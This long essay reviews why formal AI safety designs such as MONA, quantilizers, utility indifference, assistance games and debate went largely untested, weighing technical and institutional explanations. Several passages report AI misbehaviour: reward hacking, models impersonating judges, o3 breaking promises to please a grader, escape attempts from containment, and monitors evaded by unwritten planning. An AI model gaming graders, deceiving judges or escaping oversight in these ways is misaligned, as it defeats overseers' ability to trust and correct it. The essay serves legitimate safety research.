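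The theorem measures harm by the ideal reasoner's predictions, not by what actually happens, so the guardrail can miss a hazard that the data give no hint of, even when the Predictor is perfectly honest. Bengio and colleagues also exclude misuse, honest mistakes and larger agents that use the Predictor as a component. The last exclusion matters because LawZero hopes to use Scientist AI to monitor and block the actions of other companies' agents.

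No finished Scientist AI existed to test in July 2026. The paper lists requirements for the program that would convert text into records of claims, but gives no complete algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the experiments on the theorem's assumptions as proposals. It also says that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which goes further than the theorem. A system becomes less useful whenever its guardrail raises a false alarm and withholds an answer.

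### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that formally verifying even simple properties of software was a very heavy burden because it needed highly specialised labour. They expected AI to take over much of that work. By late 2026, AI could write proofs far beyond what most software needs. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of approximate computation. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean version is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

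Hardly anyone had understood the proofs when OpenAI released its results, but this isn't a serious problem for a verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, so people can trust the result without trusting the AI that found the proof or following its reasoning. AI has therefore made verification much easier wherever the claim is true and precisely stated. It cannot prove that an unsafe controller is safe, though a failed attempt may reveal where the controller goes wrong.

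Skill at proving theorems helps much less with the world model. It can't reveal that the battery loses capacity in the cold, because finding that out takes measurements. AI can help write models and suggest what they leave out, but someone still has to check them against the real world.

Specifications are somewhere in between. AI is getting better at turning informal mathematics into formal statements, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise specifications and find cases where two of them conflict. But there is no agreed statement of what a safe power grid is, whereas mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says even though it remains unproved. A useless system can also provably meet a careless specification, as a firewall that blocks all traffic meets the specification that no attack gets through. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, trust will come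 to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of ARIA's money pays for tools to help people check them.

### Safety cases

AI companies' closest equivalent to a proof of safety is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

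OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes safeguards that such an argument can draw on. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed computing environments and has its strongest models continually look for ways out. It tests and monitors models before and during use by its own staff, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them to the public. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

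If the strongest models try to escape for a month and fail, that is good evidence about the attacks they tried, but a later model may try something else. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. A million safe miles suggest a low failure rate, but that evidence no longer holds once other drivers get used to the cars and drive more aggressively around them. A proof would cover every attack that its model of the computer allows, including those nobody has thought of. But a safety case can include staff training, incident reports and other things that nobody knows how to express as a theorem.

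The two can also work together. A laboratory could prove that its containment software never passes data to the internet. Such software is close to the kind of security component ARIA now funds. The laboratory would still need ordinary evidence that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes and that staff have installed the software correctly.

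## Technical explanations: cost, unmet assumptions and the mismatch with language models

Laboratories might choose not to pursue these designs for three technical reasons. The designs may need too much computation, their theorems may rest on assumptions that nobody can meet, or the designs may describe a different kind of machine from a language model. The last reason explains more cases than the other two.

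### Computation

No computer can exactly calculate the choices of AIXI, the Golden Handcuffs agent or the general form of the imitator that asks for help, because these designs weigh every possible program. Other designs could run in principle, but not on problems of realistic size. An exact solver for assistance games and the exact future-tasks method both ran out of memory on small puzzles, and BoMAI has to simulate the whole world outside its room.

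Several designs, however, require little computation. Q-learning is safely interruptible without any change. MONA and DReST need only fairly small changes to ordinary training, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 needs about 100 samples per answer. Computation does not seem to be the main obstacle, or laboratories would be using these designs widely. No major laboratory appears to have reported training a production model with MONA, and only the team behind DReST seems to have trained language models with it. Q-learning is popular, but it became so long before anyone proved it safely interruptible. Best-of-*n* sampling comes closest to being an exception, but its inventors seem to have developed it without Taylor's theorem on quantilizers. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for now because of lost performance, not computing time.

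Heavy computing requirements have not always stopped researchers from building and testing a design. Veness and colleagues ran an approximation of AIXI on a workstation, and AssistanceZero handled far more possible goals than earlier studies had. Sampling or a trained network can often replace an impossible calculation. Demski and Garrabrant explain why approximation may not be enough for AIXI. AIXI is intractable because it is bigger than its world, and this also makes it unlike an agent that is inside the world. Such an agent has other problems, such as reasoning about its own parts, and a closer approximation to AIXI would not solve them.

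### What someone has to supply

A safety theorem helps a developer only if the developer can meet its assumptions. The table lists each design's main requirements and whether anyone could meet them in late 2026.

| Design | What the developer must supply | Can anyone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI and its cautious variants | A prior that includes the true environment, and a safe mentor for the cautious variants | Only in small worlds where a programmer can list the possibilities |
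| BoMAI | A sealed room, and a prior that includes everything that might influence the operator | Perhaps the room, but not the prior |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step without waiting for its results | Yes, for tasks where people can judge single steps |
| Quantilizers | A base distribution that rarely does harm | Partly: language models imitate people cheaply, but nobody can say how often the imitation would do serious harm |
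| Assistance games | A model of the user, and a set of goals that includes the user's real one | Roughly, for building houses in a game, but not for open-ended work |
| Impact measures | A baseline, and a way to measure distance from it | Yes in a simulator that can replay events, but only rough substitutes elsewhere |
| Utility indifference | One utility function for the task and another for shutting down properly | Only in toy problems |
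| POST | A model that has no preference about when it shuts down | Partly, in small models that choose between labelled options |
| Systems with a proof of safety | A world model and a formal specification | For some software and simple machinery, but not for harm in general |

Many of the inputs these designs need, such as a baseline, a list of hypotheses or the user's goal, are available for narrow tasks. This helps explain why so many of the tests took place in gridworlds and games, where a programmer can write these inputs into the environment.

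A prior that omits the truth is especially hard to notice, because the agent may still predict well. Demski and Garrabrant describe a guarantee that holds even then. If an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule gives a hypothesis a starting weight of 1/1,000, the agent's total prediction loss over its whole life (measured by the logarithm of the probabilities it gave to what happened) exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The agent therefore predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, even if all its hypotheses are false. But a safety theorem has to be about actions, and the existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well assume that the prior includes the truth (realizability). An agent could do well on every test of prediction without any theorem covering its behaviour.

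When an approximation breaks one of a design's assumptions but the result is still good, the design's protection may have survived, the test world may have offered few ways to do harm, or the agent may have been too weak to find them. The agent's weakness probably explains why it never hacked in Heath's best run of MONA with learned approval.

Suppose an experimenter thinks there is a 50% chance that the protection survived the approximation. An agent with the protection would behave well in 95% of tests, and one without it would still behave well in 80% because the test world is so simple. One good result then raises the probability that the protection survived to only 54%. If an agent without the protection would behave well in just 10% of tests, the same result would raise that probability to about 90%. The more informative experiments on these designs therefore included an ordinary agent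 that reliably misbehaved, as the MONA experiments did.

When a design's assumptions fail, a good test result applies only to agents about as capable as the one tested. A theorem could have extended the result to stronger agents if its assumptions had held. Bad results are also hard to interpret. Carey's quantilizers may have done only moderately well in Video Pinball because they had so few demonstrations to learn from, rather than because of the design itself.

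### Designs for a different kind of machine

Most of the designs assume an agent with a written objective, a known set of actions and a planner that searches for the best one. For example, utility indifference adds a correction term to the agent's utility function. A language model is a network that gives a probability to each possible next token. Whatever goals it has come from its training, and it has no utility function to edit. Developers could add the correction term to the reward they train with, but this would only reward the model for acting as if the term were part of its goals.

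The set of actions is just as unclear. An action could be a token, a message or a week's work, and a quantilizer's bound for the whole week depends heavily on which one the developer chooses. AUP also needs an action that does nothing. For an agent halfway through moving a database, that could mean sending an empty message, refusing to continue or restoring the old database, and these have very different effects.

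Alexander Turner, who had earlier led the work on AUP, questioned whether even the training reward describes a trained agent's goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) considers algorithms such as PPO, which use reward as a signal for changing the network. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as noticing rubbish and reaching for it. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes the training, it has no particular reason to press it, because training has strengthened habits about rubbish, not buttons. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

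One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly care about other things. Some theorems also show that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm must end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner answers that these conditions do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

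Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward channel, but sees no reason to think that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve. If that is right, theorems about ideal reward maximisers describe a kind of agent that nobody is building. The argument is a weaker objection to designs that change the training signal, such as MONA, which stops training from strengthening the first step of a two-step hack. This is useful whatever goals the model ends up with, even if it doesn't want reward.

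### Trained models that follow the grader

Turner's essay left out the effect of pretraining, which matters for language models. Pretraining data includes text about rewards and graders, so a model's reasoning may refer to them early in reinforcement learning, and training can then reinforce that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a model whose main goal is the reward signal.

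Training might also favour reward-seeking because it is simple. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that every task may strengthen a single goal that applies everywhere, whereas only tasks that involve rubbish strengthen a habit of clearing rubbish. The essay calls this far from certain, because a patchwork of narrower motives could earn just as much reward.

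There is now some direct evidence of reward-seeking. When a grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to follow the developers' intent. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of a model on large collections of invented documents (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). One copy read that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

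The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. For a version from late in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader seems to have grown during training.

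The late copy that kept its promises gave up the task to satisfy the grader, even though it had read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. This comes close to Turner's own test for a reward optimiser, which is whether an agent prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it cannot have both. But the measurement cannot show whether the model valued the grader's approval in itself or as a means to something else. The model also did not try to tamper with the reward signal, whereas AIXI would.

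If training pushes later models further in this direction, the older analysis of reward maximisers will apply to them better. MONA could then affect a model's goals as well as its behaviour. Redwood Research suggests that developers might use it to produce a model whose only goal is the return on its current action. Such a model could hardly take over the world in one action, but it might still coordinate its successive actions.

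### The case for working on existing kinds of system

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that safety researchers should focus on systems like those that laboratories were already building. He gave at least a 10% chance to "prosaic AGI", his term for human-level AI built from existing methods and more computing power, without new ideas about how intelligence works. He also thought that safety work would matter most if powerful AI came soon, and that AI was more likely to be prosaic if it did.

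Waiting to see the details of such systems would have little benefit. Suppose safety work depends entirely on some unknown detail, and its most likely version has a probability of one third. Work that assumes this version has a one in three chance of being useful, so knowing the detail in advance would make the same effort at most three times as valuable. Christiano expected most details to matter much less than this.

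Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody would be able to make prosaic AI (AI built with existing methods) safe, and wanted a deeper theory of intelligence first. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution. If this one had none, strong evidence of that would be valuable, because laboratories and governments would then have to rely on agreements to hold back. The bet on existing methods has turned out well, since the leading models of 2026 still come from them and researchers can run experiments on these models, which they could never do on AIXI.

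Defenders of theory answer that an experiment on today's models doesn't show whether the result will hold for stronger ones, and that theorists can identify the differences that matter. In the o3 experiment, for example, Højmark and colleagues put the grader and the developers in conflict because theorists had already asked how a model that pursues approval would differ from one with the intended goal. This justifies theoretical work in general, but it gives less support to any particular safety theorem, because the theorem's conclusion holds for stronger systems only if its assumptions do.

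### Debate as a comparison

Debate between AI systems shows that a proposal can have a theorem and still suit the systems people are building. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system is trained to win. The paper's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debate falls outside the seven groups because it defines a training game rather than an agent, and its theorem is about correct answers, not harm.

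The theorem replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers below 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million), when there are 82,025. The judge cannot count them all but can test a single number. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong. Bob points to a half whose count is wrong, and Alice splits that half again. After 20 splits they disagree about one number, which the judge tests.

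A fast judge working alone can solve the problems in the class P, and one who checks a single system's answer can solve those in NP. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a fast judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, a class most computer scientists believe is much larger. They call this an analogy and say only experiments can show whether debate works with people.

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so the first debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that received only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest system and a lying one argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

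### Debate with language models

Later tests used questions in ordinary language, and the results depended heavily on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early work. In 2022, short debates did not help judges. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. But when the judge had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

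*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged. In three of five model pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when the first model argued for its answer unopposed. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairings, neither was true, and debate made no difference.

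Carro and colleagues tested human judges on little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not improve it. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

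These experiments tested debate as an aid to judgement, but Irving and colleagues had proposed it as a way to train models. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters against copies of themselves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the judge's accuracy improved by about 4%.

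The most direct test of whether debate prevents reward hacking is Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The Google DeepMind team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The reward did not use the correct answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic.

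In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer who has no correct answers to compare with cannot tell when to stop training.

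Debate needed word limits to achieve this. In early runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning this way. When the team deliberately weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to players fooling the judge unless developers restrict them. They do not know whether the benefit extends beyond mathematics to questions that nobody can check automatically.

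### What made debate testable

Debate was easy to test mostly for reasons unrelated to its theorem. Irving and colleagues stress that it "does not restrict the structure of the agents", so any model that can write an argument can take part. Researchers can imitate a future gap in ability between judge and debaters by hiding a text from the judge or choosing a weaker judge. They can also check the central claim by counting how often the judge is right on questions with known answers. Partial success is still useful in debate, because a judge who is right 58% of the time is better than one who is right 41% of the time, whereas an off switch that works 58% of the time is not much use.

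The experiments provide little evidence about the theorem, which assumes perfect debaters. But theory and experiment developed together. Arnesen and colleagues describe a problem that Beth Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument too long and complicated for the honest one to rebut briefly. In 2025 other theorists designed a version of debate to reduce this problem.

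The formal safety designs MONA and DReST share debate's main advantage of specifying how to reward a model without changing its internal structure. Researchers have tried both on language models. Nobody appears to have tested AIXI's prior, BoMAI's scratch pads or the corrected utility function of utility indifference in a language model, which has no obvious place for them. Assistance games fall between these two groups. AssistanceZero needed its own planner and a program that could score every block, and the version for language models is still a proposal.

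This pattern fits the cases better than computing requirements do, since debate training was slower than ordinary training and Google DeepMind ran it anyway. There are few cases, though, and debate is one of them because people tested it. Being easy to try on a language model also doesn't guarantee that a design will be tested. A sampling-based quantilizer needs only a model, a scoring function and a random choice, yet it has been tested far less than debate.

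## Institutional explanations: who does the research and what it rewards

Yu and colleagues unintentionally came close to testing a quantilizer on a language model. They used a reward model to pick the best of up to 512 answers. Picking at random from the top five of 512 would have made a quantilizer with *q* of about 0.01, and would have taken only a few lines of code and no extra sampling. But someone had to be interested in the result, and most of the people who might have been worked in a handful of organisations, each of which had reasons to work on something else.

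### MIRI's changes of course

Taylor's quantilizers and the 2015 paper on corrigibility came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI began in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. MIRI's own history (2024) dates its focus on the formal theory of agents from 2013. In 2017 the institute moved its main effort to a programme that needed more engineering.

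Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI's formal work aimed to clear up confusion about ideas such as optimisation, so that whoever built advanced AI could understand the problem. It was not meant to tell developers how to build a safe system. MIRI compared the situation to a civilisation trying to reach the Moon before discovering Newtonian mechanics. By that standard, the paper on utility indifference was a success because it exposed the formula's faults. However, outsiders can hardly tell whether such work is going well. Soares conceded that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with little to demonstrate.

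The programme MIRI began in 2017 did involve writing software, much of it in Haskell. MIRI hoped to find a basis for optimisation that was easier to understand than gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks. It recruited engineers and kept its results private by default. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory was to blame, and outsiders cannot judge because of the secrecy.

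Money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and received about $6.4 million, most of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy. It also kept publishing some theory, including infra-Bayesianism. This framework, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment, a case most of the safety theorems leave out.

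By January 2024, MIRI expected to rank policy and public communication above research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public response to ChatGPT had made government action look more plausible. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but had lost confidence that its kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month and did not yet have a grant. That December, MIRI (2024) called extinction extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. The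 six new papers in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) come from its Technical Governance Team.

### Oxford and Berkeley

Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) when he wrote *Utility indifference* and when he worked with Orseau on safe interruption. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in its first years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom. They felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and people from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. FHI hired Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Its members later began publishing at AI conferences, partly because practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science.

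After Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £13.3 million in 2018, lack of money was no longer the problem. At its peak, the institute had around 40 staff across all its subjects. But it belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had little capacity for hiring and froze both hiring and fundraising in 2020. A large part of the grant remained unspent. Even after the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

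Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was better placed to run experiments because it was inside a large AI laboratory. Its stated aim is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counts 32 papers by its student researchers in the year to April 2023. Assistance games are one of five research areas in the report, alongside subjects such as recommender systems and attacks on existing models. No title in the report's publication list mentions assistance games, though several concern learning from human feedback. Russell devotes the most space to one result, a simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs.

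A doctoral student has good reasons to prefer a project like the Go attack. The Go programs already exist, the result is a win rate, and conference reviewers can judge it within months. AssistanceZero required a new game, a new planner and a study with human participants, and it appeared nine years after Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It came from Berkeley, so universities can do this kind of work, although it is slow.

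### The same people at DeepMind

The history of Google DeepMind is mostly evidence against the idea that the designs went untested because nobody able to test them had heard of them. That could have happened if theorists and engineers had been separate communities with separate conferences.

Jan Leike told the Future of Life Institute that he had a background in software verification, became interested in AI safety around 2012, and then came across Hutter's AIXI. ML Anthology's publication list, *Hutter, Marcus*, includes papers that Hutter wrote with Leike, Tom Everitt and Michael Cohen for IJCAI, a general AI conference. IJCAI also published the paper on the faulty reward sensor. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had published with Hutter in 2007. According to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, Hutter too moved to DeepMind in 2019.

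The overlap is clearest in 2017, when some of the people who built the standard tests for formal designs also helped to invent the method that laboratories adopted instead. According to ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane*, Legg co-wrote both the faulty-sensor paper and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which laid the groundwork for RLHF. Leike and Miljan Martic, the first two names on *AI Safety Gridworlds*, also co-wrote the human-preferences paper, with Christiano and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic.

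Assistance games have a similar link. CHAI's *Our People* lists Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the papers that defined cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game. She also directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The absence of assistance games from production models therefore can't be explained by the laboratories being unaware of them.

Recruitment did favour engineers. In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike said people with doctorates in machine learning were the scarcest kind of talent for DeepMind's technical safety team. MIRI, by contrast, had until about then known how to use only a kind of mathematician that Soares called "relatively atypical". MIRI also kept results private and tended to publish on web forums, so it fits the picture of a separate community much better than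 Hutter's circle does.

DeepMind's safety researchers also changed what they experimented on. Between 2017 and 2020 they published gridworlds and impact measures. They trained Gemini models with MONA in 2025 and with debate in 2026. The most likely reason for the change is that in 2017 no model could carry out a task described in ordinary language, so they had to use a robot on a grid instead. But the MONA paper still included a gridworld, and several DeepMind researchers continue to write about AIXI.

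### Competition

Companies may not adopt safe designs because doing so would make their products worse than those of rivals that don't. Suppose two companies equally share a market worth $10 billion a year. A safer training method makes a model slightly less capable, and a third of a company's customers would leave if its rival's model were better. If both companies use the method, each still earns $5 billion. If only one does, its revenue falls to about $3.3 billion. Both might prefer that both use it, but neither wants to go first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman at FHI modelled races of this kind and found that winner-takes-all contests can push competitors to rush.

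Some of the record fits an institutional explanation. KL penalties and best-of-*n* sampling are both in wide use, and they usually improve a model's answers if developers don't apply them too strongly. MONA can lower performance, and its inventors advised against using it for the time being. POST requires a model to have no preference between a short profitable task and a long one, which is hard to sell.

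But laboratories do accept some safety measures that make their models less useful to customers. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5.2 restrict what most customers can do with it in cybersecurity and biology. Such restrictions address misuse that is already evident, whereas a design like POST protects against behaviour that current models may rarely show. Even without competitors, a company might reasonably adopt the restrictions now and wait on a design like POST.

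Competition can also leave safety research of every kind with fewer staff and less computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that its staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Fortune, 2024). Leike, by then a co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned that May, saying that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. But the team's published work was largely experimental, so what happened to it does not explain why formal designs in particular went untested.

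A bigger gap in the commercial explanation is that it doesn't cover universities and non-profits, which have no product to protect. They did run some of the tests. The SafeLife game came from a non-profit, an independent researcher extended MONA, and the test of AUP in SafeLife needed so little computing time that a student could run it. Many other cheap tests were never run. Nobody appears to have approximated the cautious imitator with several language models, or to have compared memory use in the way BoMAI's theorem requires. MIRI had $7.4 million a year and FHI had a grant it could not spend, but neither published experiments with a quantilizer on a language model.

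Until a few years ago, academics could test most designs only in small simulated worlds, because there were no capable language models that anyone could download and retrain. That partly excuses the shortage of tests, but it doesn't explain why they are still rare in 2026.

### Results that somebody can measure

Safe designs are awkward to work on for anyone who needs to show results, because the loss of performance is visible at once, while the benefit may not appear until models become more capable. Suppose a design prevents a kind of sabotage that today's model would attempt in one task out of 10,000. A team that runs 1,000 tasks without the design has a 90% chance of seeing no sabotage. If it sees none, it can report only that the design made the model slower.

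This affects academics and non-profits as much as companies. FHI's early researchers needed papers that a philosophy department would recognise, and CHAI's students needed papers for machine learning conferences. AIXI Labs, a new safety organisation built around AIXI, says that universities have largely abandoned algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that the universal prior comes from. It also warns that safety laboratories can be tempted to pursue quick feedback and visible progress for their own sake.

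Expectations that powerful AI will arrive soon also discourage slow theoretical work. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median forecast for human-level AI was nine years. On that forecast, a theory that needs ten years of work would more likely than not arrive too late. MIRI sold no products and had patient donors, yet it still gave up its formal programme because the work was too slow. This is the strongest piece of evidence against a purely commercial explanation.

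Experimental research is under the same pressure. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from the goal of fully explaining neural networks and towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Full explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already used tools for such translation as a basis for monitors, though the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team changed direction even though it was studying real language models and so did not have the formal designers' problem of describing the wrong kind of machine.

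Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of safety researchers or funding that separates formal designs from other work. The best recent estimates concern a broader question. *PSA*, an online post about who works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, names two small organisations, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A reply beneath it puts the number doing direct alignment research at "a few hundred", mostly because it also counts people who improve the honesty or supervision of existing models. The post and the reply agree that far more effort goes into incremental improvements than into methods meant to work at any level of capability.

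Formal work still receives funding. ARIA and LawZero have tens of millions between them, and AIXI Labs has a grant from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. But ARIA moved money towards security software with machine-checked proofs, which can show results in weeks.

### Whether experiments are relevant yet

Some theorists would not run experiments even with unlimited funding. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes spending days reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and finds it hard to see how an experiment would help. Altair argues that the powerful agents in question do not exist, that building one to study it would be far too dangerous, and that existing models do not yet show the behaviour the theory is meant to explain. Altair also argues that researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to make sense of it, as mathematicians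 did when they worked out the theory of computation before anyone had a general-purpose electronic computer.

In the longest reply, a reader objects that mathematics alone cannot show that a theory fits the world. People and current AI models are both partly agents, the reader argues, so a theory of agency should predict something about one or the other. If it predicts nothing about either, there is little reason to expect it to fit the first very capable AI. The reader also points out that a proof that an algorithm is fast in principle may be useless if the constants are enormous. The performance bound for the Golden Handcuffs agent has the same weakness.

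Another reader defended Altair with examples such as Einstein's thought experiments and Turing machines, which began as pure reasoning. The critic answered that people remember the successes, and that even these survived because somebody later compared them with observations.

In the same discussion, Cole Wyeth gave a small example of theory leading to a test. If language models approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor, they should predict the output of random programs fairly well without special training. Wyeth reported that they apparently do, but called the evidence loose.

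Altair's answer to the critic was more modest than the original post. Altair aims to apply the theory eventually, and intends to work out how once it yields strong claims. After more than three years the theory has not reached that stage, and it may need several more.

This is a fair defence of early research, when there is nothing definite to test, but it does not cover the designs with finished theorems. Quantilizers, DReST and the Golden Handcuffs agent all come with definite claims under stated assumptions, so by Altair's own standard somebody should now be working out how to apply them.

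### Will results carry over to stronger systems?

Laboratories defend experiments partly on the grounds that they become more relevant as models improve, because the failures researchers can study come to resemble the ones they fear. According to the reply to *PSA* that counts a few hundred researchers, better supervision, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and the study of how training generalises will probably remain useful for stronger models. Many researchers also hope to align systems only slightly better than people and then use those systems to help align the next ones.

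Theorists answer that this selects for the wrong methods. The easiest way to control a weak model often works only because the model is weak. For example, a monitor may catch bad plans because the model writes them down, and fail once a model can plan without writing. Such a method would pass every test until failure became dangerous, and a system able to resist correction might prevent a second attempt. One commenter grants that theory without experiments has a poor record, but prefers it to an experiment on a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control.

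The commenters also argued about history, and their most useful example was the nuclear reactor. Physicists in 1939 to 1941 built piles of uranium that could not sustain a chain reaction, and measured how many new neutrons each neutron produced on average. If that number is 0.9, one neutron leads to about ten in total before the reaction dies out. If it is above 1, the reaction grows. The physicists could not calculate the number from theory, since it depended on details such as impurities in the materials. But they knew from the theory what to measure in a safe pile and what the result implied for a dangerous one.

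AI safety has no accepted quantity that researchers can measure in a weak model and use to predict when a stronger one will escape control. Finding one would take both theory and experiment. Until then, the theorists are right that good behaviour in today's models proves little about much stronger ones, but so does a theorem whose assumptions nobody has checked on any model. The reply that defends incremental work says that incremental methods may break down if AI improves very fast, and that machine learning researchers underrate foundational research. Neither side has given a good reason to leave a finished design untested.

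### Cheaper research

AI can now do some of the testing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

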